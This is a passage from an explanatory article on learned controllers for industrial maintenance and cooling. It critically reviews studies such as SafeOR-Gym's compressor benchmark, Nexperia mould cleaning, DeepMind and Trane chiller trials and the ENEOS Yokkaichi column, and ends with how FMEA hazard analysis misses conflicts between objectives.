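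Li and colleagues report that over five days their method cut total cost by 23.7 per cent compared with a fixed maintenance plan, mostly by reducing maintenance from 20 hours to 13. But they describe the fixed plan as one hour a day for each of two machines, which makes 10 hours, not 20. At their price of $100 an hour, a 10-hour fixed plan would have cost about $230 less than the new method. The equation is useful whichever figure is right, but the claimed saving needs checking.

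Their model also assumes that wear is gradual and predictable, with no sudden failures. In practice, a controller usually has to infer wear from noisy signals such as vibration. Suppose that after two shifts the invented machine is in good condition four times out of five and worn one time in five. Its chance of failing in the next shift is 5 per cent if it is in good condition and 55 per cent if it is worn, so the average is still 15 per cent.

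To decide whether to run a third shift, the controller can compare the gain with the value of the time. If the chance of failure is *p*, another shift yields 10 × (1 − *p*) units on average. It takes one shift, plus three more with chance *p*, because a repair takes three shifts longer than the maintenance it replaces. At 6.19 units per shift, running on is worthwhile if

10 × (1 − *p*) > 6.19 × (1 + 3*p*)

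which holds when *p* is below about 13 per cent. Without a sensor, *p* is 15 per cent and the machine should stop.

The controller now also has a vibration alarm, which sounds for 90 per cent of worn machines and 10 per cent of good ones. Out of 100 machines, it sounds for 18 of the 20 worn ones and 8 of the 80 good ones. The chance of failure is about 40 per cent after an alarm and 6 per cent without one, so the controller should stop for maintenance if the alarm sounds and run a third shift if it does not. If it always stops for maintenance after the third shift, output rises from 6.19 to 6.54 units a shift, a gain of almost 6 per cent.

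In *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process Framework for Operating Condition Optimization*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to bearings with five levels of wear and a failed state. Their controller keeps a probability for each level and updates it using vibration measurements. It then takes the action with the highest expected long-term reward.

### Running slower as a third choice

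Sometimes a machine can also be run more slowly. Suppose the example machine can make 8 units instead of 10 in its third shift, with a 5 per cent chance of failing instead of 15 per cent. That shift yields 8 × 0.95 = 7.6 units on average. In the time it uses, the best full-speed schedule would average 6.19 × 1.15 = 7.1 units, so the slower shift is worth running. Two shifts at full speed, one at the slower speed and then maintenance give 6.30 units a shift, slightly more than the best full-speed schedule. If slowing down cut the third shift's output below about 7.5 units, stopping after two shifts would be better.

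Slowing a machine down reduces the total wear from a given amount of work only if doubling the speed would more than double the wear per hour. In the equation that Li and colleagues use, halving the speed halves the wear per hour, but the work takes twice as long, so the total wear is the same.

Xu and colleagues let their controller choose one of three speeds or stop for maintenance. Production earns 1.2, 1.3 or 1.5 per cycle depending on speed, while maintenance costs 6 and a failure costs 25. The best policy they found was to run slowly while the bearing was healthy, speed up as it wore and maintain it shortly before failure. In simulations, this earned 31 per cent more than always running at the slowest speed, which was the best fixed speed. Always running at the fastest speed lost money. If the fixed-speed policies included no preventive maintenance, part of the gain came from maintenance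 rather than from changing speed.

Running slowly at first makes sense in their model because a new bearing has a 7 per cent chance of moving to the next level of wear in each cycle at the slowest speed, and a 44 per cent chance at the fastest. The advice to speed up later is based on the model's strange estimate that a bearing at the last level before failure has an 89 per cent chance of failing in the next cycle at the slowest speed, but only a 28 per cent chance at the fastest.

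A possible explanation is that the model attributed damage from the load to the low speed, because the slowest bearings in the test data carried the heaviest load, 12 kilonewtons against 10 for the fastest. The paper also lists only one bearing lifetime for each combination of speed and load. A factory's engineers should test the effects of speed and load separately before running its most worn bearings at full speed on this evidence.

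## Simulated plants: how learned controllers scheduled maintenance

The invented machine had only four schedules worth comparing. A plant with several machines and changing prices has too many to list, so researchers have tried reinforcement learning on simulated plants. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Purdue University and ExxonMobil, presents nine simulated industrial planning problems. In one, a controller must keep three compressors supplying gas while taking them out of service for maintenance. This problem is a useful test because the designers score money and broken limits separately, and because an ordinary optimisation program can find the best plan for comparison.

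### Three compressors and no storage

The compressors belong to an air separation unit, a plant that splits air into nitrogen and oxygen. The plant has to meet a daily demand for both gases for 31 days. It has no storage, so the controller cannot build up stock before stopping a compressor. The controller can only run the other compressors harder or buy gas from outside at an inflated price.

Each day the controller receives:

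- forecasts of demand and electricity prices for the next 30 days, which are always correct
- the number of days since each compressor's last maintenance
- the number of days left in any maintenance under way
- whether each compressor is eligible for maintenance yet

It then sets each compressor's output, decides which compressors to send to maintenance and chooses how much gas to buy.

Every compressor has a maximum number of days between services, but the controller does not receive this number and has to learn it from penalties. In a second version of the problem, each compressor is equally likely to fail at the maximum, one day earlier or two days earlier. A cautious controller would therefore service it at least two days before the maximum.

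### Separate scores for money and broken limits

The reward for each day is

reward = −(cost of electricity + cost of gas bought).

This reward alone would be highest if the plant did nothing. The duties to supply gas and maintain the machines appear in a separate violation score, which adds penalties for:

- supplying more or less gas than customers need
- letting a compressor reach its service limit without scheduling maintenance
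- servicing a compressor too soon after its last service
- interrupting or prolonging a service
- ordering output from a compressor that is in maintenance

The training methods try to maximise the expected total reward while keeping expected total violations at or below 25. Several of them do this with an adjustable weight, λ. They maximise

reward − λ × (violations − 25)

and raise λ when violations exceed 25 or lower it when they do not. The designer still chooses the budget of 25 and the weight of each type of violation within the total. A score of 20 could come from one missed service or from many small supply errors. The budget also permits some violations, so it is weaker than a strict constraint.

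The simulator corrects many bad orders. If a compressor reaches its limit and the controller has not scheduled maintenance, the simulator records a violation and starts the maintenance anyway. Nothing breaks, and forced maintenance takes no longer than planned maintenance. Unlike with the invented machine, neglecting maintenance therefore reduces output only slightly and mainly adds violation points.

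Two of the published formulas do not match their descriptions. In the text, purchased gas counts towards supply, but the formula for the supply penalty compares demand with the compressors' output alone. If the code follows the formula, buying gas costs money without reducing the penalty, and a controller should learn never to buy any. The penalty for servicing a compressor too early has a minus sign, which would make early servicing reduce the violation score. Both may be misprints, which anyone using the benchmark can check in the public code.

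### Results of eight training methods

Ramanujam and colleagues trained controllers with eight existing methods and evaluated each one over 10 episodes. The table gives average spending (the reward without its minus sign) and average violations.

| Method | How it handles limits | Spending, fixed failure days | Violations, fixed | Spending, random failure days | Violations, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
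| TRPOLag | adjustable weight, small changes to the policy | 1,273 | 20 | 1,217 | 21 |
| CPO | keeps each change within the budget | 1,284 | 30 | 1,240 | 8 |
| OnCRPO | switches between raising reward and cutting violations | 1,277 | 26 | 1,244 | 103 |
| FOCOPS | simplified version of a constrained update | 1,143 | 616 | 1,188 | 962 |
| P3O | penalty that grows while violations are over budget | 1,188 | 752 | 1,179 | 939 |
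| SACPID | weight set by a feedback controller, learns from stored experience | 274 | 11,461 | 524 | 8,600 |
| SACLag | adjustable weight, learns from stored experience | 274 | 11,461 | 274 | 11,521 |
| DDPGLag | adjustable weight, learns from stored experience | 1,701 | 11,676 | 1,701 | 11,676 |

With fixed failure days, only TRPOLag stayed within the budget of 25, though CPO and OnCRPO came close. With random failure days, both TRPOLag and CPO stayed within the budget.

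Gurobi, an optimisation program, calculated the best plan that obeyed every limit. For the random version, it was given the failure days in advance, so no real controller could be expected to match its plan. Ramanujam and colleagues consider a problem solved to "reasonable optimality" if a controller has fewer than 25 violations and a reward within 35 per cent of the optimum. They list both compressor problems as solved. In the fixed version, only TRPOLag can have passed, so it spent at most 35 per cent more than the optimum. The optimum must therefore have been at least about 940.

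That is a loose standard for a plant whose main expense is electricity. When the forecasts are perfect and the failure days are fixed, an operator could use the optimisation program. A learned controller would have to offer something else, such as faster decisions or better handling of uncertainty, but this test gives little evidence of either.

TRPOLag, CPO and OnCRPO all spent 3 to 4 per cent less in the random version than in the fixed one. Earlier failures cannot lower the cost of the best plan for the same supply, so the difference probably comes from chance in training or from supplying slightly less gas. Small differences between the methods in the table therefore mean little.

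### Which limits the controllers broke

SACLag and SACPID spent about a fifth as much as TRPOLag because they failed to supply the gas. Ramanujam and colleagues report that SACLag had the highest rates of both unmet demand and missed maintenance, and that SACPID behaved the same way in the fixed version. The two controllers' results in that version are identical to two decimal places, which suggests that both had settled on the same extreme actions.

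A low penalty weight probably doesn't explain SACLag's violations. TRPOLag's plan cost 998 more than SACLag's but had 11,441 fewer violation points, so any weight above about 0.09 per point would have made TRPOLag's plan score better. SACLag's training should have kept raising the weight while violations were so far above the limit. The failure therefore seems to come from how SACLag learned. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that learning from stored experience, much of it produced by earlier versions of the controller, gives poor estimates of current violations, but they did not run an experiment to isolate this cause.

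DDPGLag failed differently, spending more than any other method while still not meeting demand and interrupting or prolonging services. Its scores were the same whether failures were fixed or random. A controller that requested maintenance every day and bought gas from outside would produce this pattern, because its compressors would never run long enough to fail. If so, SACLag did too little maintenance and DDPGLag did far too much, although both trained on the same problem.

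P3O never fully learned to meet demand, although it eventually stayed within the other limits about as well as the best methods. FOCOPS performed similarly. Both spent less than TRPOLag in the fixed version, so they probably supplied too little gas. Their violations in the evaluation also differed markedly from those at the end of training, so an engineer who approved either controller from its training record could have been misled.

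The paper's appendix contradicts itself about missed maintenance. It states that these violations stayed low for all methods, but then that SACLag's rate was persistently the highest. The first statement may have been written before the team added SACLag, since the same sentence appears in an account of only five methods.

### A ranking that favoured the worst violators

Having kept money and violations apart during training, Ramanujam and colleagues combined them in a weighted sum to compare the finished controllers. They rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and calculated

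S = α × reward − (1 − α) × violations

for 101 values of α between 0 and 1. They named as best the method that won over the widest range of α. In the fixed version, this was a tie between SACLag and SACPID.

Repeating the calculation with the published averages shows why:

- TRPOLag wins when α is below about 0.36
- FOCOPS wins when α is between about 0.36 and 0.60
- SACLag and SACPID win when α is above about 0.60

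The last range is slightly wider than the others. Rescaling turned the gap between 20 and 11,461 violations into a gap of about 1, and the difference in spending into a gap of 0.7. A controller that supplied hardly any gas could therefore make up for it by saving electricity. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling can shrink large differences in violations and favour methods with high rewards.

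An engineer can rank the controllers more sensibly by treating the budget as a constraint, first rejecting every controller with more than 25 violations and then comparing spending among the rest. Only TRPOLag passes in the fixed version. CPO also passes in the random version, but TRPOLag is about 2 per cent cheaper.

### Cleaning a mould: the learned controller and a fixed rule

A simulation based on factory records shows more clearly what learning can add. In *Maintenance Planning with Deterioration by a Reinforcement Learning Approach*, Leenen, Geurtsen and colleagues (2024) studied a production line at Nexperia, a chip manufacturer. The last machine on the line does injection moulding. Residue builds up in its mould and lowers product quality, so workers clean it every 12 hours. Cleaning restores quality but stops production.

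The machine closes its mould once per stroke. Workers cleaned it after about 1,900 strokes on average, but the number varied widely because the machine was not always running during those 12 hours. Some cleanings therefore came too early and others too late.

Leenen and colleagues simplified the line to the moulding machine, the machine before it and the buffer of products waiting between them. At each step, the controller chose whether to clean or continue based on whether each machine was working, how full the buffer was and how many strokes had passed since the last cleaning. The reward was the output of good products, calculated as the machine's normal output times a quality factor taken from past tests. Cleaning had no separate penalty because the output lost during cleaning already lowered the reward.

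They trained the controller to maximise average output per step, without discounting later rewards. They also calculated a near-optimal policy with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the value of future states and requires the probability of every change between states. For comparison, they simulated the current 12-hour schedule and several rules for cleaning after a fixed number of strokes. They ran each policy ten times, for ten simulated years each time.

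| Policy | Throughput | Change from 12-hour schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Every 12 hours | 6.831 | – |
| Every 1,000 strokes | 6.118 | −10.43% |
| Every 1,600 strokes | 6.795 | −0.52% |
| Every 1,900 strokes | 6.955 | +1.82% |
| Every 2,200 strokes | 6.978 | +2.16% |
| Every 2,500 strokes | 6.942 | +1.63% |
| Learned controller | 6.967 | +2.00% |
| Dynamic programming | 6.988 | +2.31% |

The learned controller beat the current schedule, but cleaning every 2,200 strokes did slightly better than the controller. Even cleaning every 1,900 strokes, close to the factory's existing average, gave about nine-tenths of the learned controller's gain. Most of the benefit came from counting strokes instead of hours, which any factory could do without machine learning.

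Leenen and colleagues nevertheless describe reinforcement learning as the most promising technique in their experiments. They argue that because it came within about 0.3 per cent of dynamic programming without knowing the probabilities, it might work on longer lines where dynamic programming is impractical. That may be true, but this test does not establish it. Reinforcement learning would still have to outperform the fixed-stroke rule on a longer line.

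The near-optimal policy reduced the conflict between cleaning and production by cleaning more readily when the machine before the mould had broken down. The moulding machine would soon run out of work anyway, so stopping it then lost less output. On this small line, using the extra information raised output by only about 0.15 per cent over the best fixed rule.

In another SafeOR-Gym problem, ordering stock for a supply chain, a simple rule did much better than the learned controllers. Ordering a fixed amount whenever stock fell to a set level earned 10,949, within 3 per cent of the optimum of 11,266, while the best learned controller earned 7,599. Researchers can miss such a gap if they compare learned controllers only with one another or with a poor existing schedule.

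### Trying 117 rewards on one task

Designers have to choose a reward before training starts, and small changes in it can matter a great deal. Wegmann, Gruenhag and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Production Planning and Control*, tested 117 reward functions on one scheduling task, which did not involve maintenance. A maker of special machinery needed floor space to install and test finished machines before delivery. The controller assigned each of 30 orders a place and a start date, and its two objectives were to reduce waiting time and deliver on time.

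The team changed one feature of the reward at a time, such as its mathematical shape, whether it came after every decision or only at the end, or whether the controller lost points for forbidden actions like placing two machines in the same space. For each version of the reward, they trained a controller and had it produce 50 schedules from five sets of past orders.

| Reward | Average waiting time (days) | Orders on time |
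|---|---|---|
| First one tried | 16.3 | 42.7% |
| Best | 12.8 | 49.5% |
| Worst of the published examples | 42.3 | 13.5% |

The best reward was the cube of a term that fell as average waiting time rose. It had no term for delivery dates, but it also gave the best on-time rate. In this task, starting work sooner usually means finishing sooner, so reducing waiting time usually helps meet delivery dates too. A designer who gave every objective its own term would have complicated the reward for no benefit.

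Strong penalties for forbidden actions made the results much worse. The simulator already rejected those actions and required the controller to choose again, so the penalties were not needed to keep the schedule valid. Wegmann and colleagues do not establish why the results worsened, but large penalties may have obscured the small differences in reward between a good schedule and a mediocre one. In the bearing benchmark described earlier, multiplying the penalty for failure had almost no effect. Increasing a penalty is therefore an unreliable way to make a learned controller safer, even when the penalised action is clearly bad.

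Rewards given only at the end of a schedule also performed worse than rewards given after each decision. Maintenance may have the same problem, because its benefits also come late. The 2021 flow-line study had already tested a simple maintenance reward against a more sophisticated one, according to the review by Wegmann and colleagues.

The gain from the best reward is probably somewhat overstated, because picking the best of 117 results on the same five sets of orders favours rewards that happened to suit those orders. Changing one feature at a time also misses features that work well or badly together. The features allow 1,728 combinations, too many to test fully with this much training, but experiments that vary several features at once can detect some of these interactions.

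### Five objectives for a group of pumps

A study of pump maintenance shows how two terms in the same reward can conflict. Yasuno (2026), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Condition-Based Maintenance of Multi-Pump Equipment*, trained controllers to maintain several pumps at once. The reward adds five parts:

- points for each pump, depending on whether its condition is normal or abnormal
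- the cost of maintenance, with a discount for servicing pumps at the same time
- a penalty if maintenance spending varies too much
- a bonus based on the share of pumps in normal condition
- a bonus for maintenance actions that the designer considers appropriate

The discount makes it cheaper to service several pumps together, but doing so concentrates spending and can trigger the penalty for uneven costs. Suppose servicing one pump costs 10 and servicing two together costs 16 instead of 20. Combining the work saves 4, but if the uneven spending incurs a penalty of 5, the controller will service the pumps separately. The weights determine which objective prevails, and a designer who sets them one at a time may not notice the conflict.

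The reward also counts a pump's condition twice, in the points for each pump and in the bonus for the whole group. It has no separate term for the amount of water pumped. If a controller kept the pumps in good condition, the score would therefore not show whether they delivered enough water.

The training method suits maintenance because it estimates the range of possible future rewards for each action, while most reinforcement learning estimates the average. Suppose one plan always earns 10, while another earns 12 in 19 cases out of 20 and loses 10 in the other. The second plan has the higher average, 10.9, but a controller that concentrates on the worst outcomes would choose the first. Yasuno uses this method to create safety-first, balanced and cost-efficient strategies.

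The safety-first strategy reportedly returned 3.91 times its investment. According to Yasuno, this was 152 per cent better than the alternatives, for 31 per cent more investment. Yasuno describes the system as immediately applicable in industry, but the evidence comes from 3,000 training episodes, not from use in a plant. Yasuno, the paper's only author, works for the engineering company Yachiyo Engineering. The large return is a reason to try the method on real pumps alongside an ordinary schedule, though the return there may not be as large.

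### The wear model limits the test

In all these maintenance simulations, the designers decided how machines wear and what maintenance does. A controller's behavior can reveal consequences of those rules that the designers did not expect, but not physical effects they left out.

In the compressor problem, a compressor's wear depends only on the number of days since its last service, not on its load. A compressor run at full output every day would need maintenance no sooner than an idle one. The best simulated plan might therefore put most of the work on the most efficient machine. In a real plant, that machine might wear out first, at a time when the others could not replace its output. No amount of training would reveal this conflict, because it does not exist in the simulator.

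The mould study assumes that residue lowers product quality but does not make the machine break down more often. If residue also causes jams, waiting for 2,200 strokes could lose more output than the simulation predicts. The quality estimates are also least certain at high stroke counts, because the factory has few test results from moulds that have run that long. Following the simulation would move maintenance from about 1,900 strokes, where the factory has experience, towards this less-tested range.

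Repeated runs do not reduce this uncertainty. The 95 per cent confidence intervals in the mould study are only about 0.00002 wide, but they reflect chance variation within the simulated line, not errors in the wear model. Leenen and colleagues also considered upper and lower limits for quality at high stroke counts, which are a better guide to what might happen in the factory.

Bad results in a simulator are therefore more informative than good ones. SACLag failed even with perfect forecasts, only three compressors and automatic correction of missed maintenance, and a real plant is unlikely to be easier. TRPOLag's success shows only that it can handle the conflicts the simulator's designers included. Nexperia could test one of the missing effects by letting a single mould run past 1,900 strokes, inspecting the products closely and recording any jams.

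## Learned controllers in working plants: building cooling and a distillation column

Tests on real equipment can reveal wear that a simulation leaves out, but few published studies include them. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of data-centre control based on their abstracts. Eighteen tested their controller only in simulation, and five used physical hardware or a working facility.

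Some companies have let learned controllers run cooling systems and, at a Japanese chemical plant, a distillation column. The designers gave these controllers goals such as using less energy or holding a liquid level steady. Where they dealt with equipment wear at all, they mostly used fixed limits and hand-written rules, or left it to other people.

### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built software that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and operators decided which recommendations to follow. Two years later, Google announced that the software was controlling the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it works. Every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use.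 The software discards actions that would break a safety limit or whose effects it cannot predict confidently, then chooses the one it predicts will use the least energy. The data centre's own control system checks that choice against separate limits before carrying it out. Operators can return to conventional control at any time.

Google claims that direct control reduced the energy needed per unit of cooling by 12 per cent at first and by about 30 per cent nine months later, compared with past performance. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the earlier recommendations had saved around 40 per cent. The difference may be partly deliberate, because Google kept the new system within a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings for greater reliability.

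All these figures come from the company. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the 40 per cent claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says the claim is still the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that other operators may learn little from such figures about what they could save.

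Google's operators learned from the recommendations to spread cooling across more machines. This can save energy because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed use a quarter of the power of one at full speed (2 × ½³ = ¼) and move about as much air. Gamble and Gao do not discuss wear, but the two fans also run for twice as many hours in total, so they will need more servicing if they wear mainly with running time.

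### Trials in two commercial sites

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give a much fuller account of two later trials. The team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplies building management systems. The trials took place on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both sites used chillers, large refrigeration machines that supply cold water for cooling a building's air.

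Every five minutes, the controller's reward was

reward = −(energy used by the chiller plant).

Everything else that mattered, including comfort and safety, had to be expressed as a constraint. There were 59 limits on the controller's commands and 24 on measurements such as water temperature. The team had considered applying a penalty for each broken limit on a measurement, but found it very hard to get anyone to say how large the penalties should be.

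At each step, the controller generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings, and ten neural networks predicted the energy use and measurements for each one. The controller rejected combinations that seemed likely to break a limit, leaving a larger margin where the networks' predictions differed more. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but about 5 per cent of the time it tried a promising but uncertain one to learn from the result.

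The building managers had never needed to write down their requirements so exactly. Some limits contradicted one another and left the learned controller with no permitted action. It then handed control back to Trane's rule-based controller, and this fallback served as a priority rule for conflicts that nobody had foreseen. Other limits ruled out actions that the old controller took routinely, so the team relaxed those limits.

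Each trial lasted three months, and the two controllers ran the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and discarded the first two hours after each changeover. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the other site, and kept within the limits about as often as the old one. Trane had tuned the old controller beforehand, so the savings at an average site might be larger. These trials are better evidence than Google's comparison with past performance, which could also reflect other changes at the data centres.

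The same design could not measure wear, because both controllers used the same chillers on alternate days and any damage that one caused would also have affected the other's results. Three months is also a short test, since mineral scale, dirt and corrosion reduce a chiller's performance over months or years, according to Luo and colleagues.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the trials as field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It classes them as reinforcement learning but excludes Google's data centres, because no public first-hand source shows that Google's system is more than predictive control. Luo and colleagues call their core algorithm similar to Google's. Equipment wear depends less on which label applies than on the controller's objective and time horizon. In the commercial trials, the learned model included only energy use, over a horizon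 of only 15 minutes.

### How often a chiller may switch

A controller can save energy by changing the number of chillers in use. In the trial data, two chillers used more energy than one when demand was around 200 tons (a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of cooling), but less at 800 tons. A controller designed only to minimize energy use would therefore switch a chiller on or off whenever demand crossed a break-even point between those levels. This might happen many times a day, and each start strains the machine.

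Luo and colleagues allowed chillers to turn on and off at most once every two hours, to prevent overly frequent cycling. They do not mention wear, though protecting the machine is a common reason for such a limit.

*Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (2026) describes a much smaller machine, a heat-pump compressor rated for about 150,000 starts. A controller that acts every five minutes could start it at most every ten minutes, or 144 times a day, and would use up those starts in less than three years. With the limit of one start every two hours, they would last 34 years. A large chiller may have a very different rating, but the limit would still cut its maximum number of starts to a twelfth.

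The two-hour limit also requires the controller to predict further ahead, because it should turn a chiller off only if the others can meet demand for the next two hours. Luo and colleagues therefore used rules written by engineers to decide how many chillers to run, and the learned model chose the remaining settings, such as temperatures and flow rates.

They also left out the order in which the chillers start and stop, which can change only every few weeks and has to balance running time across the machines. So hand-written rules and the existing system still controlled the two decisions that most obviously affect wear. The trials show that a learned controller can save energy within such rules, but they don't show that it can weigh energy against wear.

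A designer could instead put a price on each start. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* divides the compressor's replacement cost of about €2,000 by its 150,000 starts to get 1.33 cents per start. The reward subtracts this amount for every start, along with the cost of electricity and a charge for discomfort. The controller should then start the compressor only if doing so is worth more than 1.33 cents. Unlike a two-hour limit, a price allows an extra start when the benefit is large enough. But a compressor that never stops incurs no wear cost under this reward, so if its bearings wear with running time, the designer also needs a price per hour.

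In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha (2025) designed a controller for four chillers at an Australian university. A priority rule gives the controller no credit for saving energy until it meets cooling demand and keeps the returning water within a set temperature range, while a small penalty discourages frequent switching. They report electricity use of 66.5 megawatt-hours over two months, against 92.4 under the existing rules, a saving of 28 per cent. They do not describe a live trial or report how often the chillers switched, so some of the saving could have come from extra starts.

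### Newer cooling systems

Researchers and companies have since reported other live systems. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a controller for 2,000 hours in a working commercial data centre. It learned from past operating records and set the fans and water valves of the air-cooling units. They report that it used 14 to 21 per cent less cooling energy without breaking any limit. Its reward starts from a constant and subtracts weighted terms for:

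- the cube of each fan's speed, which represents the fan's power use
- how far each water valve is open
- air near the servers that is too warm
- air leaving the cooling units that is too warm

The reward has no term for how often the fans change speed or the valves move. A valve that moves every few minutes scores the same as one that stays still, if the average opening and the temperatures are the same.

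Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that the company trained its cooling controller in a simulator because learning on live equipment could interrupt service or let the equipment overheat. In *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), Meta claims that a pilot cut the energy used by supply fans by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent, and says it has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centres. Meta gives no figures for wear or repairs.

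None of the 28 control studies that Ullah and colleagues examined counted embodied carbon, the emissions from making equipment. If a controller saved electricity but wore out its fans sooner, the results would leave out the emissions from making replacement fans, which could cancel part of the benefit.

### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

A distillation column separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. ENEOS Materials uses one at its Yokkaichi plant to purify butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Changes in the liquid level inside the column can spoil the product. Conventional controllers had not kept the level steady while making good use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. When they captured less waste heat, the plant had to buy or make more steam.

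Almost all the public evidence comes from ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa, which supplied the learned controller. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports an ENEOS manager's talk at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage.

The companies introduced the controller gradually. They trained it on a simulator built from plant data, and engineers reviewed its behaviour. Operators then checked its recommendations for six months and entered by hand the ones they accepted. Starting on 17 January 2022, the controller operated the valves directly for 35 days. According to Control Global, nobody had to take over during that time and the column produced nothing below specification. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, fixed rules limited what the controller could do, and operators could switch it off.

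In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of testing. It claimed that the controller used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. According to a footnote, this figure refers to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's steam. By the 2026 talk, the controller had been running for more than four years, through regular maintenance shutdowns, and ENEOS said the model had caused no problems.

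None of these accounts describes the reward, so outsiders cannot see how the controller weighs a steady level against saving steam, or whether it has any reason to avoid moving the valves. This could matter because tighter control of a level often requires more valve movement, which wears the valves. The controller keeps the level within 5 per cent of its target, and the plant's staff want to reduce that to 2 per cent. If ENEOS has kept records of valve positions, it could easily check whether the valves move more than they did under manual control.

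Yokogawa's accounts also differ on how the controller coped with changes to the plant. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa claimed that "the same AI control model could remain in use" after workers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. But it later described a new, more stable version that began running in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown that followed the 35-day run. "Same model" might mean the same basic design, or the announcement might refer to a different shutdown. If engineers updated the model while workers were changing the plant, the result shows only that the updated model worked afterwards. Four years of operation are better evidence of reliability, though Control Global does not report how many versions ENEOS used or how much the equipment changed.

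### Separate software for production and maintenance

ENEOS and Yokogawa mention condition-based maintenance (servicing a machine when measurements show that it needs it) only as something to investigate in future. Researchers often treat process control and maintenance separately as well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Optimization in Automation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2025) divides manufacturing applications into four fields: process control, which aims at product quality, efficiency and safety; production scheduling, which aims to allocate work over time; maintenance planning, which aims at less downtime and longer equipment life; and inventory management. The cooling trials and the Yokkaichi column fit this pattern, although a survey's categories do not prove that factories are organised in the same way.

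This separation can hide a conflict between objectives. Suppose a pump wears out after 5,000 running hours and the maintenance department services it every 4,000. A new production controller saves energy but makes the pump wear 30 per cent faster. The pump now wears out after about 3,850 hours, before its service is due. Until then, the production department sees a lower energy bill, and the maintenance department sees every service done on time.

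Suppose each service costs €10,000. At one service every 4,000 hours, maintenance costs €2.50 an hour. If the pump wears faster, the department would have to service it about every 3,080 hours to keep the same relative safety margin, at €3.25 an hour. If the controller saves €0.50 an hour in energy, the factory loses €0.25 an hour overall, although the production department can truthfully report a saving.

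Software that predicts failures may not solve this. If it learned from sensor data collected under the old controller, its predictions may depend on how that controller ran the machine. Somebody has to tell the maintenance department that the pattern of use has changed, or the software has to measure wear directly.

Maintenance can also make a production controller's settings wrong. At one of the sites that Luo and colleagues studied, the temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe. The supply water had to stay at or below 45°F. The controller learned to save energy by setting the chiller to 47°F, which still produced water at 45°F. But if a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47°F, above the limit. The controller retrained every day and would probably adapt, but the water might exceed the limit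 first. A technician who didn't know that the controller relied on the sensor's error would have no reason to expect this.

### The lack of incident reports

Luo and colleagues, ENEOS and Yokogawa report no case in which their controllers damaged equipment or caused anyone to postpone maintenance. Luo and colleagues do describe smaller failures, in which their controller broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action. The building's system then took control away from it, and the team had to investigate the cause. Such events show the safeguards were needed but reveal little about gradual damage.

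The absence of reported damage is weak evidence that none occurred. The people who built or bought these controllers wrote the accounts of them or supplied the information. The crashes and blackouts described earlier led to public investigations because people died or millions lost power. When a chiller needs a new compressor two years early, the only result is a repair bill, which the owner has little reason to publish. The mechanic who replaces the compressor may not know that the control software has changed, and even an owner who suspects the software would have trouble separating its effects from those of age, weather or a faulty part.

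The record at Yokkaichi is also short, given how rarely serious damage might happen. Even if ENEOS would have reported every case, a controller that damaged equipment once every 16 months on average would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of running for four years without damaging any. A fire or an explosion would be harder to keep quiet than a worn valve, so the lack of reports is better evidence against disasters than against faster wear.

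## Finding conflicts before a system runs

Hazard analysis is the search for dangers in a design before anyone runs the system, usually using diagrams and specifications. It can reveal conflicts between objectives before they cause damage. Analysts look for different things depending on the method they use, so the choice of method affects which conflicts they find.

### Why a list of failures misses conflicts

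Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. The analyst divides the system into components, writes down what each one does, lists the ways it can fail and traces the effect of each failure on the whole system. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which the analyst also scores severity, probability and detectability from 1 to 5, then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 125.

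For a ship's engine, the FMEA list would include a cooling pump that stops, a sensor that wrongly reports low pressure and a protective shutdown that fails to act. It would probably not include a shutdown that correctly stops the engine when cooling pressure is low, because that shutdown is working as designed. The shutdown may even be listed as the safeguard against a stopped pump. Because FMEA covers failures, one cause at a time, it does not prompt the analyst to ask whether a working safeguard suits the ship's location. A careful analyst could still find the danger by tracing the effects of a power failure through to the ship's steering.

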